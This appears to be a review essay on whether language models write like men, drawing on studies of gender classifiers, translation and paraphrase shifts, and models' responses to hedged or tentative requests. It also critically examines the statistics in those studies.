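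"Gendered style" can also refer to what readers perceive as masculine or feminine, whoever the writer is. For *Feels Feminine to Me* (2025), Chen, Falk and colleagues asked 130 American native speakers of English to rate short texts from 1 (very feminine) to 5 (very masculine). Each of the 510 texts received ten ratings. Some came from the Blog Authorship Corpus, about 71,000 blogs that Schler and colleagues gathered in 2004. Researchers often use this corpus to test programs that predict gender, though Chen and colleagues describe the links between the texts' features and their authors' identity as relatively weak.

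To measure agreement they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between people who rated the same text, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings had nothing to do with the texts. Because the scale is ordered, a disagreement between "very feminine" and "very masculine" counts for more than one between neighbouring ratings. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.22, so people disagreed 78% as much as they would have if the texts had made no difference. Among the ratings people felt most confident about, alpha rose only to 0.31.

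Ten of the raters repeated the task six months later and agreed only moderately with their own earlier ratings. Agreement between raters was also modest, and the instructions may have raised it by listing features commonly linked to each style and giving examples.

Ratings also varied slightly with the rater's gender. Women tended to rate texts as more feminine, and men and non-binary people as more masculine, especially when they felt confident. The rater's gender, the source of the text and the other fixed factors in the statistical model together explained about 3% of the variation in ratings.

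Writing that readers perceive as masculine isn't always typical of men. Raters perceived texts with many adverbs as more masculine, although earlier research had linked adverbs more strongly to women. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2014 analysis of social media by Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, who found words associated with each gender but emphasised that these associations change with context and don't divide people neatly into two groups. Many men and women don't write in the style people expect of their gender.

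Comparing a model's text with what men and women wrote in the same genre is a much better test of whether the model "sounds male" than relying on readers' impressions or gender classifiers.

### Can a model detect an author's gender?

Language models may pick up differences that readers miss. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) trained probes on the internal activity of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two families of language models that are tiny by today's standards. The probes predicted whether a man or a woman had written a text. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, combines the share of cases a probe finds with the share of its predictions that are right. With the large version of RoBERTa, the probes reached 80.7 on Facebook posts by public figures but only 57.3 on posts by members of the US Congress. Lauscher and colleagues attribute the gap to people revealing less about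 themselves in formal settings.

Lauscher and colleagues also compared models trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and then RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion. The probes generally improved as the amount of pretraining text grew, with no sign of levelling off. Models needed much less text to learn to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Averaged over all the tasks, the step from 1 billion to 30 billion words added 8.6 points, more than all the earlier steps combined. RoBERTa did not belong to the same series of models, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for that gain. If the trend continued, recent models, which train on trillions of words, would represent a writer's gender more clearly than these did.

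Topic could explain much of this. An actress and a male footballer post about different things, so a probe can tell them apart even if their styles are the same. Lauscher and colleagues also did not check how well a simple classifier could predict gender from the words alone, a comparison that undermined similar claims about Llama-2 and its users. Their results show that the models encode some information about the author's gender, but not whether they use it to predict the next word.

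Further training can also make a writer's gender harder to recover from a model's internal representations. When Lauscher and colleagues probed versions of RoBERTa that had received extra training on tasks such as judging sentiment, they found this effect in some cases, mainly in the later layers. An instruction-tuned model may therefore represent a writer's gender differently from its base model.

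Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, came closer to identifying the words a model relies on. They fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL, an openly available model, to name the author of passages of 20 to 50 words from 81 novels that 27 novelists published between 1839 and 1937. It named the right author for more than half of the passages overall. It did much worse on novels they had left out of the fine-tuning, but still about six and a half times as well as chance.

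Hicke and Mimno then measured attention, roughly how much weight the model gives each word of the passage as it produces the author's name. The words that most distinguished women novelists from men were "her" and "she". Among the 50 words most distinctive of men, the only pronouns were "we", "us", "our" and "his".

The same pattern appears in the British books. Men's fiction there had 56 uses of "we" and its forms per 10,000 words, compared with 43 in women's, and "she" was more than twice as frequent in women's fiction as in men's. This agreement is striking because the methods are so different and the novels come from different periods. But only seven of Hicke and Mimno's 27 novelists were women, so the habits of two or three of them could account for much of the result. Attention is also an imperfect guide to what influences a model's answer, and a high rate of "she" mostly reflects whom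 the novel is about rather than style.

### Do men and women write about people differently?

In the British fiction, feminine pronouns made up 55% of all forms of "he" and "she" in women's books and 34% in men's. In non-fiction, the figures were 37% and 16%. If men wrote three quarters of a collection of such novels, about 40% of these pronouns would be feminine, compared with about 46% if men and women wrote equal shares. Having fewer women authors can therefore widen the gap between how often men and women are mentioned in a model's training data.

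It would not necessarily be trained on different descriptions of them. In *Shirtless and Dangerous*, Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein (2016) analysed about 600,000 amateur stories, totalling 1.8 billion words, from the story-sharing website Wattpad. They knew the gender of 475,000 authors, 46% of whom were women. From each sentence they extracted the verbs that followed "he" or "she" and the adjectives that described male and female characters. Paid workers then sorted the 2,000 most common of these words into categories such as "strong", "violent", "submissive" and "childish".

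The stories were full of stereotypes, but men and women wrote almost the same ones. The odds of a word for strength were about twice as high for male characters as for female ones, while female characters were more often weak (1.73 times the odds), submissive (1.66) and childish (1.54). For each common verb and adjective, Fast and colleagues calculated how strongly male and female writers linked it to male or female characters. The correlation between men's and women's figures was 0.98, and both groups linked 94% of the words more strongly to the same gender of character.

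They also trained a program to guess an author's gender from the stereotypes in a story. It was right 53% of the time, against 50% by chance. Men wrote about 54% of the stories whose author's gender was known, so unless the test used equal numbers of each, always guessing "man" would have done just as well. Only one of the program's 32 measures was significantly related to the author's gender. Men were slightly *more* likely than women to write female characters who do physical things, such as chasing or lifting.

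The similarity between men's and women's writing seriously weakens the step from "men wrote most of the text" to "the model learned men's stereotypes". When both genders write almost the same associations, changing women's share of the text barely changes the average association. On Wattpad, the odds of punching were 2.13 times as high for male characters as for female characters in men's stories, and 2.0 times as high in women's. Raising women's share of the text from a quarter to a half would lower the weighted average from about 2.10 to about 2.07, and a model trained only on women's stories would still learn to associate punching more with men.

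Argamon and colleagues checked by hand 1,000 uses of "he" in the British books to see how many were generic, referring to a person of either gender. Among women's uses, 17% were generic, compared with about 10% of men's, so men were not the main source of the default "he" in this corpus. The researchers expected women to use the generic "he" less as language reform spread, so newer writing may look different.

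Fast and colleagues acknowledge that their method works on single sentences and misses the plot, so it can't distinguish a heroine who dies leading a rebellion from one who dies waiting for rescue. Stereotypes can also be slightly milder in one gender's writing even when the correlation is high, and women were a little less likely than men to describe female characters as hysterical. The study also covers only amateur fiction. Men and women might differ more when they argue about harassment or describe an illness, where their experiences differ and the conventions of romance and adventure stories don't apply.

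The Wattpad stories also complicate the finding that women write more about women. Men on Wattpad used 1.23 masculine pronouns for every feminine one, and women used 1.25. Fan fiction may be part of the reason, since it made up more than a third of the stories and had the highest ratio of any genre, at 1.45. Pronoun counts also miss heroines who narrate in the first person. Still, adding more fiction by women to a model's training text would raise the share of text about women if that fiction resembled the published British novels, but would barely raise it if the fiction came from Wattpad.

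## Do models write like men?

A model could learn mostly from men's writing and still not sound noticeably masculine, because men's and women's writing overlaps so much. Researchers have found no consistent masculine or feminine style in text that models compose. When models translate or rewrite other people's text, gender classifiers, which are programs that predict whether a man or a woman wrote something, often rate the result as more masculine than the original. But these classifiers are often wrong, and they may be classifying formal writing as masculine.

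### Six models answer Reddit posts

Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025), in *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, ran the most direct test. They collected open-ended posts from 175 Reddit communities, on subjects from homeschooling to life on other planets, along with users' replies of 100 to 300 words. They then had six models reply to posts from the same collection. A classifier scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how likely it was that a woman had written it.

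| Writer | Average score | Standard deviation | Comments attributed to women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.639 | 0.251 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.602 | 0.256 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.600 | 0.264 | 70% |
| Reddit users | 0.591 | 0.300 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.580 | 0.260 | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.553 | 0.242 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.535 | 0.282 | 57% |

Three models scored higher than the human commenters and three scored lower. The table gives the results with randomness turned off. When Sotto Porat and Rabinovich allowed some randomness, the averages barely changed, although GPT-4.1 fell from just above the human average to just below it.

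Most of these differences were statistically significant, but they are small. With thousands of comments from each model, even tiny differences can be significant. Claude's average, the furthest from the human average, is about 0.2 standard deviations below it. If the predominance of men's writing had pushed all these models towards a masculine style, we would not expect half of them to write in a more feminine style than the people they were imitating.

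The models' scores also varied less than the human scores, even though the models were prompted for variety. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich point out that Giorgi and colleagues found something similar in 2021 for spambots, automated accounts that post on social media.

Most Reddit users have been men, so a model could score the same as the site's human commenters and still write more like men than like women. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich couldn't compare the models with men and women separately, because Reddit's users post anonymously.

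The prompt is another difficulty, because it told each model to "behave like several social media users" and to make the comments differ as if different people had written them. This tests how a model imitates a crowd, which may be quite unlike how it normally writes. For example, one of Claude's replies to a post about memory loss began "Holy shit, yes!", which is not how Claude usually answers a question about someone's health. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich acknowledge that the prompt may have affected the results.

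### What does the classifier respond to?

The classifier attributed 65.6% of the human comments to women, which is suspicious for a site where most users have been men. Suppose that women wrote a share $w$ of the comments, and that the classifier got every one of those right. The proportion $f$ of men's comments that it wrongly attributed to women must then satisfy

$$0.656 = w + (1-w)f$$

If women wrote 44% of the comments, roughly their share of Reddit's American users in 2025, then $f$ is 39%. If they wrote a third, $f$ is 48%, and the classifier did little better than chance on men's comments. Any mistakes on women's comments would raise both figures. Women may have written an unusually large share of this sample, which included forums on parenting, baby names and knitting, but their actual share is unknown.

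It is also unclear what data the classifier learned from. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich tried several classifiers and chose this one because its results looked the most reasonable on inspection. They downloaded it from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and its page there, *Gender-Classification*, describes the training data only as "an unknown dataset". They write that their classifiers learned from Reddit discussions. That is true of their personality classifier, but the page doesn't confirm it for the gender classifier.

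The page gives the classifier's accuracy as 100%, which is suspiciously high. Koppel and colleagues reached about 80% on formal documents that averaged tens of thousands of words, and short texts are harder to classify. A perfect score suggests that the test examples contained something that gave away the answer, or that they overlapped with the training examples. Either way, the score is little evidence of how well the classifier can judge a Reddit comment.

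Sotto Porat and Rabinovich checked whether the scores made sense by listing the communities with the highest and lowest averages. Among the human comments, forums for parents of toddlers, new mothers and people choosing baby names scored as feminine. Among the models' comments, forums about knitting, sewing and cooking scored as feminine. Forums about politics, soccer and stocks scored as masculine. These rankings are plausible, but a program that recognised only topics would produce them too.

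Individual examples also suggest that topic matters a lot. A user's enthusiastic comment about *100 Girlfriends*, a Japanese cartoon series, scored 0.999, perhaps because the title contains "girlfriends". Comments about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek scored 0.001 when a Reddit user or Mixtral wrote them and 0.107 when GPT-4.1 did.

This weakens the audit's main result. The people and the models were replying to the same kinds of posts, so a classifier that responds mainly to topic would give them similar scores even if their styles differed. The similar averages are therefore some evidence against a large difference in style, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

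Other gender classifiers are no more reliable. *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee, 2023) tested three that are publicly available online: uClassify, Readable and HackerFactor's Gender Guesser. The tools were right roughly half the time on 480,000 Reddit comments and about a million Tumblr posts by men and women. Two of them advertise 70% accuracy. Both can also answer "neutral" or "unknown", which may partly explain why they did so badly.

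All three tools were less accurate on men's writing than on women's. uClassify did worst, correctly labelling only 13% of men's comments on Reddit, even though it was trained on equal numbers of blogs by men and women. Its only possible labels are "male" and "female", so it would label a model that wrote exactly like these men as female 87% of the time. On Tumblr, all three tools also labelled most posts by non-binary people as female.

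The test itself has a weakness, because Jaiswal and colleagues inferred the writer's gender from the forum for most of the Reddit comments, assuming that only men post in forums for men. Some of the tools' apparent mistakes may therefore be due to wrong labels. The same labels may also have inflated the score of the classifier that Jaiswal and colleagues trained. It reached 83% on Reddit, where recognising a forum's usual subjects would often be enough to match the label, but only 66% on Tumblr, where the bloggers had stated their own gender.

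### What "male-coded" means

Sotto Porat and Rabinovich write that a few earlier studies found "a tendency toward male-coded language" in models, and they call this unsurprising given how much of the training text men wrote. They cite two articles, but neither measured whether a model's own style resembles men's.

In a 2023 study, Hadas Kotek, Rikker Dockum and David Sun gave models sentences about two people identified by occupation, such as a doctor and a nurse, and asked which of them "he" or "she" referred to. The models tended to choose the person whose job matched the gender stereotype. In a 2024 study, Shweta Soundararajan and Sarah Jane Delany had models write sentences about men and women, and analysed the words the models used to describe each.

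Both articles are about how models treat the people in a text. A model could write in a style typical of women and still describe every nurse as a woman. Such stereotypes are also weak evidence of who wrote the training data, since men and women on Wattpad wrote almost the same ones.

Counting gendered words has a similar limitation. The counts depend heavily on what the texts are about, and a text can be full of words like "mother" and "actress" without being in a feminine style. *A perspective on gender bias in generated text data* (2024) counts words that dictionaries class as male or female in three collections of ChatGPT's writing. Female words were more common in the two small collections, of 109 and 90 texts, and male words in the large one, of nearly 27,000 answers. Human answers to the questions used for the large collection fell in between.

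### Translations that sounded like someone's father

The best-known evidence of a masculine style comes from machine translation. In *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020) used Trustpilot customer reviews whose writers had given their age and gender. They selected about 400 reviews in each of five languages, split almost equally between men and women, with a mix of ages that matched the country's population. They translated the reviews with Google Translate, Bing and DeepL, and used a classifier for each language to guess the writer's gender from the originals and the translations.

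The table gives the percentage of reviews that the classifiers attributed to women. The true figure was 50%, or 48% for Italian.

| Translation | Original | Google | Bing | DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 48% | 37% | 35% | 35% |
| Italian to English | 47% | 37% | 43% | 36% |
| French to English | 47% | 49% | 48% | 49% |
| Dutch to English | 49% | 47% | 47% | 44% |
| English to German | 49% | 59% | 58% | 58% |
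| English to French | 49% | 49% | 52% | 54% |
| English to Italian | 49% | 45% | 44% | 41% |
| English to Dutch | 49% | 40% | 43% | 40% |

The pattern is more mixed than the summary people often give, that "machine translation makes writers sound male". German reviews looked much more masculine when translated into English, and Italian ones mostly did. French and Dutch reviews changed little. English reviews looked more masculine in Dutch and more feminine in German, with all three systems. The translations into English also made the writers seem older.

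Hovy and colleagues think the most likely cause is biased training data, with too much writing by older men, especially in English. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not examine the three companies' data. If they are right, the German data must have been more balanced than the English data, or even have included more writing by women than by men, and there is no independent evidence of that.

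The size of the German result is also hard to explain by style alone. The English classifier had an F1 score of 0.62, so it was right about 62% of the time. If it was equally accurate for both genders, it would attribute 38% of the reviews to women even if men had written all of them. It attributed only 35 to 37% of the translated German reviews to women, although women had written half. So the translations looked at least as masculine as English reviews written entirely by men. Either translation replaced almost every trace of the women's style with men's, or the classifier was reacting to something peculiar to translated text.

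*Personalized Machine Translation* (Rabinovich, Patel and colleagues, 2016) found that an author's gender is harder to detect after translation by a person or a machine, and that the signs of translation are stronger than the signs of the author's gender. Hovy and colleagues trained their English classifier on reviews originally written in English, so it was not trained to separate signs of translation from signs of gender.

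Two later publications by the same research group support the calculation more than the conclusion, because neither is an independent replication. *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing* (Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy, 2022) reanalysed the Google translations from German and Italian with a second type of classifier, which attributed 39% and 36% of them, respectively, to women. The result therefore did not depend on the first type of classifier, but the reviews and translations were the same. *Gender and Age Bias in Commercial Machine Translation* (Bianchi, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports the result for the same three systems. The findings describe translation software from around 2020, not the language models that many people now use for translation.

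### What happens when a model rewrites someone's text?

Rewriting text in the same language is a cleaner test, because one classifier can judge both versions. Bianchi and colleagues ran the English reviews through an automatic paraphrasing program. The classifier attributed more of the paraphrases than of the originals to men. The size of the reported change implies that women's apparent share fell to about 40%.

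In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, half of them women. The prompts were neutral, such as "Rephrase the following text". The researchers trained classifiers on the original speeches and applied them to the rewritten ones.

Rewriting made gender harder to detect. The classifiers' average F1 score fell from 0.694 to 0.623. Random guessing would have scored 0.495, so rewriting removed a little over a third of their advantage over chance. The classifiers also chose "male" too often. This effect was small ($d$ = 0.37), but Sourati and colleagues report that the shifts were consistent across models and prompts.

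Rewriting reduced some gender differences more than others. In the original speeches, women used more words for negative emotions than men did ($d$ = 0.25), and rewriting almost eliminated that difference ($d$ = 0.09). Women also used more social words, and that difference shrank only from 0.36 to 0.28.

A classifier can rate a text as more male after a model edits it, even if the model added nothing typical of men. If the classifier associates emotional words with women, any editor who cuts such words, for whatever reason, will make the text look more masculine. Models seem to tone down strong language. Bianchi and colleagues found that paraphrasing made hateful tweets look less hateful, in one case because the paraphrase dropped the word "savage". Whether the model added a masculine style or removed a feminine one may make no difference to a woman who asks it to polish her letter, but it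 matters for the claim about training data, because blandness could have many causes.

The rewritten speeches also looked much more like speeches by older people ($d$ = 1.09) and Democrats ($d$ = 1.35), and gender was not the largest shift. If a shift towards men were enough to show that men wrote most of the training text, these shifts would show the same of older people and of Democrats. People over 55 probably did not write most of the web, so something other than who wrote the text must account for at least some of these shifts.

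Congressional speeches are also an unusual sample because they run from the 1870s to the 2010s, and no woman sat in Congress until 1917. Unless the men and women in the sample spoke in the same periods, the classifiers may have partly learned to tell old speeches from recent ones. Sourati and colleagues balanced the sample by party and age group, but that would not fix this.

In *Inclusivity in Large Language Models*, Pervez and Titus (2024) had Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large rewrite 946 scientific abstracts by men and 418 by women, inferring gender from first names. They then counted words in categories such as emotion, politeness and insight.

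Their article concludes that the models magnify differences between men and women, but it misreads its own statistics. It reports, for example, that women used 5.86 times as many words as men. The figure of 5.86 is a $t$-statistic, which measures how confidently one can say that two averages differ, not how many times larger one of them is. With $n_w$ abstracts by women and $n_m$ by men, the size of the difference in standard deviations is approximately

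$$d \approx t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_w} + \frac{1}{n_m}} = 5.86\sqrt{\frac{1}{418} + \frac{1}{946}} \approx 0.34$$

So women's abstracts were longer by about a third of a standard deviation.

Read correctly, the figures mostly show that rewriting narrowed the differences between men's and women's abstracts. Of the 11 differences that were statistically significant in the originals, Claude narrowed nine, and Gemini and Mistral narrowed seven each. For example, men's original abstracts were more polite than women's, and Mistral reduced that difference from 0.33 standard deviations to 0.17.

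The models did increase some differences between men's and women's abstracts. Men had used more words for positive emotions, and all three models widened that gap, Claude from 0.22 to 0.36. After rewriting, women's abstracts also contained more words about achievement, and men's more about curiosity, although the originals had not differed significantly in either. Comparing more than 30 categories would probably produce a few changes by chance, but these appeared with all three models.

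The study can't show whether the models made women's writing more like men's. Pervez and Titus compared women's abstracts with men's before and after the models rewrote them, but didn't report whether the women's abstracts moved towards the men's original style or both moved towards a third style. They also didn't separate the abstracts by academic field, so some differences between men's and women's abstracts may come from their subjects, and a model that kept to the subject would preserve those differences.

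### Masculine or just formal?

A tendency to write formally could explain several of these findings. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (PNAS, 2025), Alex Reinhart and colleagues had versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 continue the beginnings of texts written by people. They compared the results with the real continuations, using the linguist Douglas Biber's list of grammatical features that distinguish kinds of writing. The instruction-tuned models wrote dense, noun-heavy prose and used nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, like "development") about one and a half to two times as often as people did.

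Dense, noun-heavy prose, the informational style, is more common in men's writing, so a classifier could easily take it for masculine. But the models seem to use this style even more than men do. In the British books that Argamon and colleagues analysed, men's non-fiction had 18% more nouns followed by "of" than women's, and 8% more determiners. If the difference in nominalisations is similar, a model that uses 50 to 100% more of them than people do also uses far more than the average man.

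Formality is a better explanation. The features that men favoured in those books were mostly features of non-fiction, so a model that answers a casual question in the style of a report will look masculine on these measures, whoever wrote its training text. If a model has learned men's style, its writing in any genre should be close to the men's average for that genre, whereas if it is just too formal, it should go past the men's average, even further from the women's. The figures for nominalisations fit the formality explanation, although Reinhart and colleagues did not compare models with men and women separately, only with people in general.

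In the same study, instruction-tuned models differed from people more than base models did. If the heavy use of nouns appears mainly after post-training, the examples and ratings that developers used at that stage are the more likely causes. The only team of raters whose gender makeup is known, the one for InstructGPT, was close to balanced. Base models may still write more like men in ways that this comparison could not detect.

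Post-training also gives models habits that many people would call feminine. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich also measured personality, and all six models scored higher than Reddit users on agreeableness, the tendency to be warm and cooperative. Many of the models' replies opened with phrases like "I'm so sorry to hear that you're feeling this way". Women on average use more words about feelings and relationships, so a classifier that relied on those words might label a sympathetic reply as a woman's, even though one that counted nouns might label it as a man's.

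## Do models read women's writing as well as men's?

Models respond differently to some stylistic habits more common among women, such as hedging, but there is little evidence that they understand women's writing less accurately. In programming, where it is easy to check whether a model did what the user asked, men's and women's prompts produced equally correct code. The clearest differences are in how formally models reply to a tentative request and how they rate a tentative answer.

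### Whose words do models predict best?

A model that learned mostly from men's writing should predict men's words more accurately than women's. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models*, came close to testing this by giving people and 17 models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, a cloze test, which involves filling in a missing word. The test closely resembled the models' training, in which they predicted missing or following words. For "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___", half the people answered "cry" and 11% answered "complain", while one model gave the highest probabilities to "run" and "bark".

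The answers came from 307 people, who between them completed 3,085 sentences and reported their gender, age, education and race. Zhang and colleagues split each trait in two, which gave 16 groups, such as white women under 38 with less education. They measured how often a model's top choice was among a group's most common answers. The gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups ranged from 3.6 to 10 percentage points, with a median of 5.7.

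The models matched young white men best and young non-white men worst. Older white people also fared poorly. The poor match for young non-white men suggests that men's predominance among writers isn't the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues note that young white men are also known for contributing the most to Wikipedia and social media. That fits the idea that models best predict the people who wrote their training data, but only if those people are grouped by race and age as well as gender.

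The result for non-white men depends on very few people. Only 47 participants were non-white, so the eight non-white groups averaged about six members, and the smallest had two. Young non-white men with less education also gave answers unusually far from those of the participants as a whole, so a model that predicted the majority's answers perfectly would still have matched theirs poorly, whoever wrote its training text.

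These models are also tiny and old by today's standards. The gap shrank from 4.9 points in the smallest GPT-2 model to 3.6 in the largest, but it tended to grow with size in the BERT and RoBERTa families. We therefore can't infer from these results how large the gap would be in a current model.

### Are men's words more "stable" inside a model?

In *Masculine Defaults via Gendered Discourse in Podcasts and Large Language Models*, Teleki, Dong and colleagues (2025) looked for a disadvantage in how a model represents small conversational words, such as "like" and "well". They use "masculine default" to mean any setting that rewards men's typical behaviour or treats it as normal, not only the assumption that a person is male.

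The researchers transcribed the first ten minutes of 15,117 podcast episodes, one from each show. One program estimated the speakers' gender from their voices in the first 30 seconds. Another grouped words that tended to occur together into 100 "topics". Most of these were ordinary subjects, such as pregnancy or sport, but a few consisted almost entirely of conversational words. One such topic correlated at 0.33 with how long women spoke, and another at 0.20 with how long men spoke.

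After removing overlapping words, Teleki and colleagues had two lists of ten words. The women's list included "like", "really", "feel" and "life", and the men's included "going", "got", "yeah" and "week". "Life" and "week" are not conversational fillers, so the lists probably reflect subject matter as well as style. The women's topic was less common in podcasts about technology and politics (a correlation of −0.20), which also suggests that genre is involved.

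They then devised a measure called D-WEAT, short for Discourse Word-Embedding Association Test. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. Teleki and colleagues took three-sentence segments from women's podcasts and replaced words on the women's list with random words from the men's list. They did the reverse with men's podcasts. For example, "I was going, hey" might become "I was like, hey". For an original segment $s$ and its altered version $s'$, they calculated

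$$\Delta_{\text{men}} = \sum_{a \in A_{\text{men}}} \left[\cos(a, s') - \cos(a, s)\right]$$

where $A_{\text{men}}$ is a list of eight words such as "man", "he" and "brother", and $\cos$ measures how similar two embeddings are. They calculated $\Delta_{\text{women}}$ in the same way with words such as "woman", "she" and "sister". If $\Delta_{\text{men}}$ was larger, the segment had moved towards men.

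When at least one word was replaced, about 60% of the women's segments moved towards men in an OpenAI embedding model, and about 55% of the men's segments moved towards women. Teleki and colleagues conclude from the larger figure that men's words have a "more stable and robust representation", which could make models work better for men.

The evidence for this is weak. There were at most 300 segments from each gender, so the five-point difference has a standard error of about four points and could easily be chance. The article also contradicts itself about the men's segments, because elsewhere it describes most of them as moving towards *men* after gaining women's words. If that is right, replacing words pushed the text towards men whichever list the new words came from, perhaps because random replacements produce odd sentences.

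Even a reliable difference would not show that the model understands men better. D-WEAT measures whether the model's representation of a text moves closer to "man" or to "woman" when some of the words change. A model could represent "like" as slightly feminine and still understand every sentence that contains it. Teleki and colleagues didn't test whether the model was worse at finding, summarising or answering questions about women's podcasts. They also cite research showing that measures of embeddings don't reliably predict bias in such tasks.

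### What happens when a request is more tentative?

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied the replies that users receive. They took 427 real requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. The women's style had more hedges ("maybe", "sort of"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), collective words ("we", "our") and expressive adjectives ("lovely"). The men's style was more direct. For example, one request began "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review" in the men's style and "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal" in the women's.

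They gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model. The table shows the average results for GPT-4. The formality figures come from the main experiment, and the others from a repeat in which each request also included a name for the signature.

| GPT-4's replies | Emails, women's style | Emails, men's style | Job applications, women's style | Job applications, men's style | Resignation letters, women's style | Resignation letters, men's style |
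|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 201 | 212 | 284 | 284 | 259 | 262 |
| Letters per word | 4.92 | 4.97 | 5.27 | 5.41 | 4.87 | 4.87 |
| School grade needed to read it | 9.6 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Formality score | 60.2 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 67.7 | 59.7 | 61.0 |

For emails and job applications, the differences in word length, grade level and formality were statistically significant but small. The men's style produced text that was about a third to half a school grade harder to read. The formality score compares noun-like words with verb-like ones, so a higher score means a more informational style, which is more common in men's writing.

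Van Koevering and Field also report that requests in the women's style get shorter replies, but this is the weakest of their main findings. The difference in length was significant only for GPT-4's emails, and not in the repeat. The other models also tended to give simpler replies to the women's style in emails, but Mistral showed almost no differences in job applications. Neither Gemma nor Mistral showed any differences in resignation letters, although 27 letters are too few to rule out a moderate effect. However, GPT-4's emails had a more varied vocabulary when the request was in the women's style.

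GPT-4 also compared 105 pairs of its own replies and judged which writer seemed more competent. It chose the reply to the men's style 25 times and the reply to the women's style 11 times, and called the other 67 valid comparisons ties. So most of the differences were too slight to affect GPT-4's impression of competence.

### Is the model copying the style of the request?

A model might answer a casual request casually. To test this, Van Koevering and Field calculated how well each property of a request predicted the same property of the reply. The relationships were weak. In job applications, for example, the request's formality explained only 2.9% of the variation in the reply's formality. They conclude that copying the request's style can't explain the results.

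That doesn't follow, because the effect they want to explain is equally small. The difference in formality between the two sets of job applications had a p-value of 0.002, which corresponds to a $z$ of about 3.09. With 400 replies, the share of variation explained by the style of the request is roughly

$$R^2 \approx \frac{z^2}{N} = \frac{3.09^2}{400} \approx 2.4\%$$

So the request's formality explained at least as much of the variation as the entire difference between the women's and men's styles. Most of the remaining variation presumably comes from the documents' topics. Copying could therefore explain the whole difference in formality, but this calculation doesn't prove it does.

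GPT-4 copied some of the wording of the requests. Its emails averaged 1.5 hedges when the request was in the women's style and 1.0 when it was in the men's. In job applications, collective words were about twice as common with the women's style. Van Koevering and Field found that these copied words only partly explained the simpler replies.

Other results don't fit simple copying. The requests in the women's style had at least seven times as many politeness markers, but the replies to them were no more polite. Longer requests also tended to get shorter replies.

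Someone who words a request tentatively may also want something slightly different. "Let's compose an email together" invites a conversation, and the reply began with "I'd be happy to help you" before offering a draft. The measures covered the whole reply, so a friendly introduction would lower the formality score even if the email itself was the same.

### Does the model think the user is a woman?

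Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender and then produce stereotyped replies. Their experiment with names is evidence against this. They added an instruction such as "Sign off as" followed by one of the most common American names for women or men. The gender of the name had no significant effect on any measure of the replies, while the effects of style remained. If models wrote more simply because a user's style indicated a woman, a woman's name should have had some effect too.

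They also trained probes on the internal activity of a small Llama model. The probes identified the style of a request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. The high accuracy on style is unsurprising, because GPT-4 had filled one set of requests with hedges and tag questions and removed them from the other. This result shows that the model represents the difference in wording, but not that it associates the wording with women.

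Raters also found the requests in the women's style less realistic, scoring them 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.33 for the men's style and 4.37 for real requests. One request, for help with a sailing instructor's cover letter, included the line "It's our responsibility to make her stand out, after all." Some of the effect may therefore be due to this unnatural wording.

Real users rarely write like this. In WildChat, hedges appeared in about 5% of full-sentence requests and tag questions in fewer than 1%. The claim that "we" and "our" are typical of women is also doubtful, since "we" was more typical of men in both the British fiction and the novels Hicke and Mimno studied. The experiment tested requests that contained many supposedly feminine features at once, so the replies that an average woman and an average man receive probably differ much less.

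### Do models mark people down for hedging?

Tentative language has a larger effect when a model rates someone's answers. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) collected 100 job interview questions, mainly for software engineers, from sites such as Indeed, and paired each with a hedged answer and a confident one. Seven models rated the answers from 1 to 5. Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident answers 3.28. Every model rated the confident answers higher, by margins ranging from 0.41 points for a small DeepSeek model to 1.30 for Llama 3.3 70B.

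The article describes the hedged ratings as 25.6% lower, but they were about 20% lower. The larger figure is how much *higher* the confident ratings were:

$$\frac{3.276 - 2.610}{3.276} \approx 20\% \qquad \frac{3.276 - 2.610}{2.610} \approx 26\%$$

The two answers were supposed to have the same content, but in some of the published examples they differ. When asked how they balance several projects, the confident candidate mentions using "task management tools", while the hedging candidate says "I try to prioritize tasks based on urgency and impact". The confident answer names a specific method, and the models had instructions to reward depth and good examples, so part of the gap may be a reasonable response to a better answer.

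The models' explanations suggest that style mattered too. They cited a lack of detail in 90% of the hedged interviews and 80% of the confident ones, a fairly small difference. But Llama 3.3 70B's explanations included praise for the clarity of eight of the 11 confident interviews examined and none of the 11 hedged ones.

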